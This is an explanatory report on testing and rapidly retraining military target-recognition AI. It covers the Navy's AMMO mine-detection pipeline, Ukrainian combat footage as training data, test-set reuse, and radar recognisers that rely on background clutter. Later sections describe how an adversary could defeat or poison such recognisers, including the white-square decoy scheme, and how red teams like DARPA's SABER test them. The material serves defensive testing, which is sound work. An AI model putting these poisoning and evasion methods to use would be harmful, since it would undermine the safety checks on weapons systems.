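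The National Academies concluded that a clear division between the two stages had worked well for 70 years with most Air Force weapons but failed with AI. In 2023 they also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. They wanted testing to continue as long as a model is in service.

A forward base may have too little bandwidth to send sensor data home. The National Academies suggest training people to retrain and retest models in the field, then send the updates to a central system later. This could save time, but bases might end up with different versions of the same recogniser, each tested by a small team on local data.

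In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense likewise wants testers to join a project early and keep measuring once a system is in service. It lists adversaries' responses among the causes of "drift", a decline in performance as conditions change. To detect drift, it recommends comparing recent inputs with the training data, which can be done even when nobody knows the right answers. Images of striped trucks might stand out even if the recogniser missed them all, as long as the monitoring covers whole images and not just its detections. A decoy that closely copied a launcher's signature would be less likely to stand out.

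The guidebook advises testers to insist on control of the data reserved for independent tests, but it acknowledges that there were no official instructions yet on how to check training data. It also notes that some contracts may prevent government testers from querying a model separately from the rest of the system. Testers could not then feed the truck recogniser chosen images, and would have to infer its weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole drone. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act with little or no human involvement.

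The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testers. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that it requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney, a US Navy officer, adds that each armed service still decides for itself how much evidence is enough. A model that has satisfied the Air Force's testers has to start again with the Navy's. Some of that repetition is sensible for recognisers, because a model that works over roads may fail over water, but the Navy's testers are not even required to read the earlier results.

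### Faster approval and fewer independent testers

Pressure to update quickly grew in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, ordered officials to make vendors' latest AI models available within 30 days of public release. Courtney reports that permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months, or longer. The order seems aimed mainly at commercial models, but a retrained recogniser that needs the same permission could wait just as long. For software in general, the department wants contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests combined and automated as far as practicable, with testing organisations reusing one another's results.

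Congress has also asked for common standards. A defence law signed in December 2025 requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a single framework for assessing AI models, including their performance and test procedures. This might reduce the repetition between services that Courtney describes.

The Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reduction from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although the number had recovered to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The auditors warned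 that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but did not identify a case of this.

The office also withdrew 25 years of its unclassified annual reports from public view in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for recognition software, because an opponent could use a table like the one for the truck trial to park vehicles where the software is likely to miss them. But the reports were one of the public's two main sources of unclassified information on whether major weapons work, so it will be harder for outsiders to tell whether faster updating has made weapons better.

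### AMMO and the hunt for mines

By then, the US Navy had spent several years building a way to continually revise its mine-recognition software. Its underwater drones search the seabed with sensors such as side-scan sonar, which forms an image from sound echoes, and the software marks objects that may be mines.

A mine recogniser can start failing just because the Navy has moved it to a different seabed, even if no opponent has changed a mine. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, says that existing recognisers suit uniform seabeds with little marine life and do worse in cluttered coastal waters. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, told Bloomberg in an article republished by gCaptain (2024) that the bottom of the Red Sea does not look like the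 bottom off Hawaii.

Updating these recognisers used to take about six months. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Navy gave five companies agreements to build prototype tools to speed this up, as part of the AMMO project. ExecutiveBiz expands the name as "Automatic Target Recognition using Machine Learning Operations for Maritime Operations", though some of the companies expand it differently. According to DIU's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue page for one of the products, the tools had to monitor models in service, get data off the vehicles, retrain the models quickly and convert them for each vehicle's hardware.

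Arize AI's software groups similar images together. If a vehicle returns with sonar images of a mine that its recogniser was not trained on, those images may form their own cluster, which an analyst can inspect and label. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes a tool that alerts developers when incoming images differ from the training data and helps them work out why the recogniser made a particular mistake, such as classifying planes in sonar images as ships.

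The developers can then retrain the model on a platform made by Domino Data Lab, which also connects the other companies' tools. A Domino executive quoted in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) called it "the glue", because staff would otherwise need a separate login and route to the data for each tool. Weights & Biases (2024), which also completed a prototype for AMMO, makes software for recording training runs and comparing model versions. Finally, software from Latent AI fits the new model to the vehicle's computer and sends it over the air.

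Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* attributes much of the time saved to separating software updates from hardware updates, so a new model no longer has to wait for changes to the vehicle. Three teams of contractors could also work through one platform. The companies do not break down the original six months, so it is hard to tell how much each tool contributed.

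The Navy tried the whole process at an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy office responsible, said that the participants collected sensor data, trained new models to handle a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. Verdict (2024) reports that each company had deployed its part by April 2024.

### What the faster updates measure

The published times differ slightly. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the official figure of a 97 per cent reduction. Domino's page gives separate figures for retraining a model and deploying it. *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, another account of the same work, is less favourable to the company.

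| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily, reporting the Navy and DIU | Model updates | 6 months | A few days |
| Latent AI | Model updates | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |
| | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab* | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks |
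| | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |

A 97 per cent cut from six months leaves between five and six days, so most of these figures are compatible. Two weeks would still be a cut of about 92 per cent. Domino does not make clear whether retraining and deployment share the same six days or follow one another. The figures also may not include the time it takes to notice that a recogniser is failing, which is often the most important delay. In a war the Navy might learn of a new mine only when a ship hits it, whereas the organisers of an exercise know that they have put new objects on the seabed.

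AMMO may also help analysts notice new types of mine, because its monitoring tools look for unfamiliar images without waiting for anyone to report a miss. But the published results do not include how often the tools found a new type of mine or how many harmless rocks they flagged.

None of these figures is a detection rate, so a six-day update could in principle replace one poor model with another. The accounts of the 2023 exercise describe the Navy adapting to new threats once, but they don't describe an opponent studying the updated recogniser and changing the mines again. The Navy could test the recogniser against such an opponent by giving another team a copy of the updated model and time to disguise some practice mines, then scoring the recogniser separately on each type of seabed. It may have done so without publishing the results.

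The Navy evidently thinks the approach is worth funding. DIU's first contracts with the five companies were worth up to $7.5 million combined. By April 2025, when Domino received its $16.5 million deal, AMMO was expanding beyond mines. A year later, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. According to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), a Reuters report published by Military Times, the software now combines sonar with visual images.

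Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". He was describing a hypothetical case, and the Navy did not immediately comment. A week may well be enough to train and distribute a model once the data exists. But the Navy would first need images of Iranian mines, preferably on the seabed in Hormuz. If it had none, finding or simulating them would add to the week.

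### Combat footage as training data

Ukraine, by contrast, has far more video than anyone can label. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reported in June that Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, was offering more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video for training AI. The labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and ground activity. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can obtain the video. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, did not disclose where it came from.

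The number of hours of footage does not indicate how much labelled material a developer gets. Labelling one frame per minute of 500,000 hours would mean labelling 30 million frames. At half a minute per frame, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year. Labellers can work faster by letting software follow an object from frame to frame and correcting its mistakes, but the software may repeat an early error through a whole clip. The US government also pays heavily for labelling. In 2025 Enabled Intelligence won a contract worth up to $708 million over seven years to label data for American intelligence agencies.

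Ukraine's own collections are larger. OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had two million hours by December 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In March 2026 Ukraine opened a portal that gives allied governments and companies access to more than two million hours of footage. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that the collection grows by more than five terabytes a day.

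In September, Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform on which Ukraine trains its own recognition models. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames. That is equivalent to about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, though frames chosen from many different flights are worth much more than the same number from continuous video. The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, particularly for drones that must work without communications or satellite navigation.

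UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeats a 2025 statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that its Avengers software could identify about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video streams. Like the 92 per cent in the truck trial, this is an average over unspecified conditions. The figure also depends on how the equipment in the videos was counted. If a human viewer counted it, anything that both the viewer and the software missed would not have lowered the software's score.

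### Footage of what crews found and struck

The same problem affects training. Crews are likely to save and label video of targets they found, especially ones they struck. They have another reason to do so because Ukraine awards drone units points for verified kills, as *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (Livingstone, 2026) describes. A truck whose disguise worked may appear in the raw video, but nobody will have labeled it.

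Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road, 800 of them plain and 200 striped. Crews find 60 per cent of the plain trucks but only 15 per cent of the striped ones, and label every truck they find. The labelled footage will contain 480 plain trucks and 30 striped ones. Striped trucks therefore make up one in five trucks on the road but only one in seventeen in the data.

Training on this footage would give a recogniser few examples of the trucks it most needs to learn, and testing on the same kind of footage would overstate its accuracy. If it recognises 95 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of striped ones, it will score 92 per cent on the labelled trucks but find only 84 per cent of those on the road. The real figure would probably be even lower, because trucks that people overlooked are likely to be harder for software to recognise too.

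Kant told DefenseScoop that the footage includes every kind of weather and terrain. Half a million hours may well include some of each, but bad weather is probably scarce because drones fly less in fog, high wind and icing. Footage from drones that crash into their targets ends with a close view from a steep angle, but a recogniser has to pick out a truck much earlier, when it is a few pixels wide.

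Too many pictures of targets in the training data can also cause false alarms. The Department of Defense calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures that contain none because they were trained on so many pictures of giraffes. A recogniser trained mostly on successful strikes might likewise report trucks in empty fields. To prevent this, developers need footage of empty roads, farm machinery and civilian vehicles, which crews have little reason to keep.

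Labels from combat are also less certain than labels from a trial. If a crew destroys a convincing decoy and reports a launcher, the decoy may enter the training data as a real launcher, and the recogniser will learn to classify similar decoys as launchers. Someone may later correct the label using a satellite picture or an intercepted message, but only if they connect it with the video of the strike.

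Developers can reduce these biases by saving some flights in full, whether or not anything happened, and having people label a random sample of the frames. They can also search earlier video for targets that were missed. If a striped truck turns up at a depot, for example, earlier video of the road leading there may show it passing unnoticed. Staged trials can supply the remaining cases, such as striped and plain trucks parked side by side at the same distance from the camera, with ground truth that combat cannot provide.

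British companies are also limited in how they can use the Avengers data. Ukraine anonymises it and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and users cannot download it. The delay matters little for learning what a tank looks like but more for countermeasures, because the most recent footage is the most likely to show the latest paint scheme. Ukrainian developers may already be retraining on that footage while British companies wait for it.

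## What test results leave unproved

A high score on a holdout set is evidence that a retrained recogniser works, but it can have other causes. The developers may have tried many versions on the same images, the images may share an incidental feature with the training data, or there may be so few images that the score is high by chance. If the images came from the battlefield, the opponent may have arranged what they show.

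### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose developers train 100 versions of a recogniser, each of which would be right about 80 per cent of images in the long run. They score every version on the same 400 images and keep the best. Each score varies by luck, with a standard deviation of two percentage points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. The top-scoring version will therefore appear about 85 per cent accurate, but will be about 80 per cent accurate on new images.

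The problem is worse for conditions with few examples. The invented truck trial had only 50 trucks beside trees. If ten versions would each find 84 per cent of such trucks in the long run, the highest-scoring one will appear to find more than 91 per cent.

Developers can also overestimate a classifier's accuracy if they use each test result to decide what to try next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set because the analyst had already used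 that set to choose the features.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. It compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst therefore learns too little about the holdout examples to fit a model to them. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false result.

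Thresholdout needs a large holdout set. Even with 10,000 examples, its answers in the experiment could be wrong by up to four percentage points, so it would be little use with only 50 trucks. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round of testing, letting developers use the latest one to guide their work. For an army, this would mean holding back some flights from every trial and testing each release on a new batch of them.

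### How much reuse has mattered in practice

Evidence from image benchmarks is fairly reassuring about reusing test sets. Researchers had reused the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, copying the original collection methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

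The more accurate models, which were mostly newer, tended to lose less accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the images they had collected.

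Reusing the test set seems to have done little harm, but the results are less reassuring for someone fielding a recogniser. The best ImageNet model scored 11 points lower on new images carefully collected to match the originals, even though no opponent was trying to make them harder.

Reuse does less harm than the 100-version example implies, partly because real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62 per cent. If the 100 versions overlapped to a similar degree, the best would appear about 83 per cent accurate instead of 85.

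*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that entries on Kaggle, a site that runs data-analysis competitions, often scored significantly worse on fresh data than on the test set that competitors had been using. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of about a hundred competitions that found little evidence of this.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much it inflates scores to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, on the test set instead of on separate validation data. Scores were inflated on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than they vary between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same model in nearly half of the runs. The effect was larger, relative to the variation between runs, on a language task with a smaller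 test set.

Test sets for fielded recognisers are probably easier to overfit than these benchmarks. The ImageNet test set is large, with 50,000 images, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes also makes a test set harder to overfit. A recogniser that only separates military trucks from everything else has two classes. Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings barely changed, which matters to a researcher comparing methods, but a commander needs to know how many trucks the chosen recogniser will miss.

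### Radar recognisers that learned the background

A new, large holdout set can still give misleading results if it shares an irrelevant clue with the training data. The Department of Defense advises testers to check that the training and test sets are statistically similar. That makes the comparison fair, but a clue that works by accident in one set is then likely to work in the other.

The best-known example in automatic target recognition is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle from the 1990s. Modern networks identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-square image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3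 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Radar specialists have known about this problem for two decades. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods were relying on clutter (radar echoes from the surrounding ground) that was the same in the training and test images.

The blanking test shows that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not how much an ordinary network relies on that information. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated this reliance for eight networks. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and replaced these regions with noise in every combination. They then used the changes in each network's score for the correct label to calculate each region's average contribution,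 known as its Shapley value.

Clutter accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution across the eight networks. In the network with the highest share, the vehicle contributed only 27 per cent. That network also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2 per cent, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it.

All the MSTAR vehicles stood on grassland, but the vegetation's echo can vary with its height and moisture. Li and colleagues found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differed between vehicle types, and that these differences were much the same in the training and test images. When they randomised this relative brightness, the networks relied less on the clutter, although the larger networks still used its texture.

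A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya repeated the test on it, first with the same scenes for training and testing, then with different scenes for each. The table gives accuracy for networks trained and tested on each kind of image.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
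| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In familiar scenes, the network achieved most of its score even when it saw only the background. In new scenes, the background misled it. Hiding the background raised the score by eight points, but the network still got more than two thirds of the images wrong. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images also failed in new scenes, and when the vehicle was hidden it scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network.

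If a fielded recogniser had learned to rely on the ground around a vehicle, an opponent could defeat it by parking elsewhere, without paint or decoys. Shaya recommends testing every radar recogniser with the vehicle hidden and again with the background hidden, which takes only two extra training runs per setting.

Retraining can also teach a network to rely on a misleading clue. Shaya trained a network on images from a radar looking down at 15 degrees and tested it at 60 degrees, where it identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles. Shaya then included 60-degree images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types in the training data, keeping the total amount of data the same. The network now identified 68.6 per cent of vehicles of those 30 types, but only 9.0 per cent of the other ten types. It usually mistook these for one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the 60-degree view itself with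 those types.

Overall accuracy at 60 degrees would have risen from 22 to about 54 per cent, so a developer who checked only the average would have approved the change. An army that retrains on footage of the vehicles its crews find most easily could make the same mistake.

### What thirty successes prove

Suppose a recogniser finds all 30 trucks in a trial. By the same calculation as for the 21 photographs of model vehicles, this result rules out only miss rates above about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A recogniser that misses one truck in twenty would still find all 30 in 21 per cent of such trials.

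Surgeons have the same difficulty when an operation has not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple approximation, which is that after n cases without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The exact calculation gives these limits for a recogniser:

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
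|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume independent trials, so 30 frames of one truck do not count as 30 trials. They also apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. If ten of the 30 trucks were on open road, ten in a village and ten beside trees, the limit for each setting is 26 per cent. The test included no trucks under bridges, so it sets no limit for them.

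An opponent could depart from the trial's mix of conditions and park every truck where the recogniser does worst, even if the trial never included that setting. Suppose the recogniser always fails in ten of the truck trial's 960 combinations of conditions and never fails in the others. Its average miss rate across all 960 is then about 1 per cent, and a trial of 30 randomly chosen combinations has a 73 per cent chance of including none of the ten. The opponent needs to find only one of them. It cannot choose the weather, but it can choose the truck and where to park it, and learn from which trucks get hit.

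Performance can also fall quickly outside the tested conditions. Networks that Shaya trained on images from a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on other images from that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, average accuracy was 57 per cent on images taken 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. An opponent might be able to force such a change, for example by using air defences to keep aircraft so far away that their radars have to look from a shallower angle.

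### Training data that the opponent supplies

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) expects models to improve as they take in more operational data, but warns that corrupted or poisoned data could make them much worse, especially if nobody notices. An opponent can corrupt the data without access to the developers' computers, because it controls much of what their drones film.

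The simplest way to mislead a recogniser through its training data is to get false labels into the data, for example by building decoys that crews report as real launchers. But an opponent could also mislead it when every label is correct. Suppose an army paints a white square on all its decoy launchers and on none of its real ones. Analysts eventually work out which launchers are decoys and label them correctly. The retrained recogniser may then learn that a white square means a decoy, because the square is easier to detect than the difference between plywood and steel. If so, the army can paint white squares on its real launchers to make the recogniser classify them as decoys.

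Testing the retrained version on held-out images from the same footage would not expose the trick, because the white square would be a reliable clue in those images too. The retrained version might even score better than the old one.

The plan is hard to carry out, because the opponent has to guess that the developers will use this footage and has to show them enough decoys to affect the training. Until the retrained recogniser is in service, the white squares also help human analysts spot the decoys.

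The attack on spam filters is a precedent, but there is little direct evidence on poisoned military recognisers. DARPA's *SABER*, a page about a research programme on attacks against military AI, says that research has confirmed the theoretical risk of data poisoning, but that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The MSTAR networks picked up a clue that nobody had planted, which makes the white square plausible, but those results do not show how many decoys an opponent would need.

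Developers can partly protect themselves by recording each image's provenance, including which drone took it, where and when. If a batch turns out to be suspect, they can remove it and retrain. The Department of Defense wants testers to ask whether anyone has checked the data for poisoning, and suggests looking for anomalies with plots and summary statistics. It also suggests adding harmful changes to simulated training data to measure how much contamination a recogniser can tolerate.

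Human reviewers can catch false labels, but they might approve every picture of a decoy with a white square, because each label is correct. To notice the pattern, they would also have to check what else the decoys have in common.

A further safeguard is a reference set of images from the army's own trials, which developers never mix with field data. If a retrained recogniser does worse on these images, something in the new data may have damaged it. A recogniser with the white-square weakness could still pass, because no launcher in the reference set has a square. To check for this, developers could copy the reference images, add any marking that has recently become common, and see whether the recogniser's answers change.

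These checks take time that the opponent can use. If the checks add five days to a 20-day fix, and the opponent changes its countermeasure every 60 days, the recogniser is degraded for 42 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. An army might reasonably use footage from its own staged trials at once and hold back unexplained battlefield images for longer.

### Testing against a team that adapts

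A more demanding test would include an opposing team that tries to make the recogniser fail. The team should be free to design its attack for that particular recogniser, as in the best tests of published defences.

The developers would first freeze a version of the recogniser. An attacking team would then get a fixed budget, a deadline and a stated level of access, from watching the system work to having a full copy. The team could paint vehicles, build decoys, choose where to park and, if the system retrains on field data, try to contaminate that data. Independent testers would score the recogniser on vehicles and places the developers had not seen. The developers would then repair it, and the team would attack the new version using everything it had learned.

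The testers should keep their images secret until a round ends, so that the developers cannot fit the recogniser to them. The developers then need to see the failures to fix them, so the testers could release the old images for training and record new ones for the next round.

They should also record how much effort each successful attack took. The table shows invented results for three rounds. Its last column uses the earlier formula, R/(R + S), for an opponent who responds to each fix.

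| Round | Trucks found in an ordinary trial | Trucks found against the team's best countermeasure | Days to find it (S) | Days to fix it (R) | Time degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 22% | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 35% | 11 | 10 | 48% |
| 3 | 91% | 61% | 40 | 9 | 18% |

An ordinary trial would find almost no difference between the three versions, but the third is much harder to defeat. The repair times in the last column are probably too short, because developers learn about each failure immediately in a test. A real opponent without a copy of the recogniser might take longer than the team to defeat it, while one with more people might take less time.

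The effort figures are also uncertain. A team that takes 40 days may have been unlucky, and the next might need only a week. One later attack on KataGo took much less additional computing than the one before it. It would be safer to have two teams work separately and plan around the faster team's time.

### What SABER has reported

DARPA has started a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to build a team of this kind. *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the agency announced the programme on 29 January 2025. The team is to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA notes that researchers usually test attacks on AI under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and says that the operational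 risks "remain largely unknown".

Several features of the plan would make the results useful. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will vary how much the team knows about each system, to measure how much that knowledge helps. A prospective bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, given that the ground vehicle had cameras and lidar and the drone had ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA replied that the team would need to consider effects on multiple sensors. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack.

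According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, the programme begins with four months of planning. A nine-month stage follows, with four exercises meant to set baselines for the attacking and defending teams. It also includes repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles to make the attackers more effective.

DARPA's programme page does not yet give any results, such as attack success rates or the effort each attack took. The work may still be at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the defence company BAE Systems in February 2026. If the four months of planning began then, the first set of exercises would end around March 2027.
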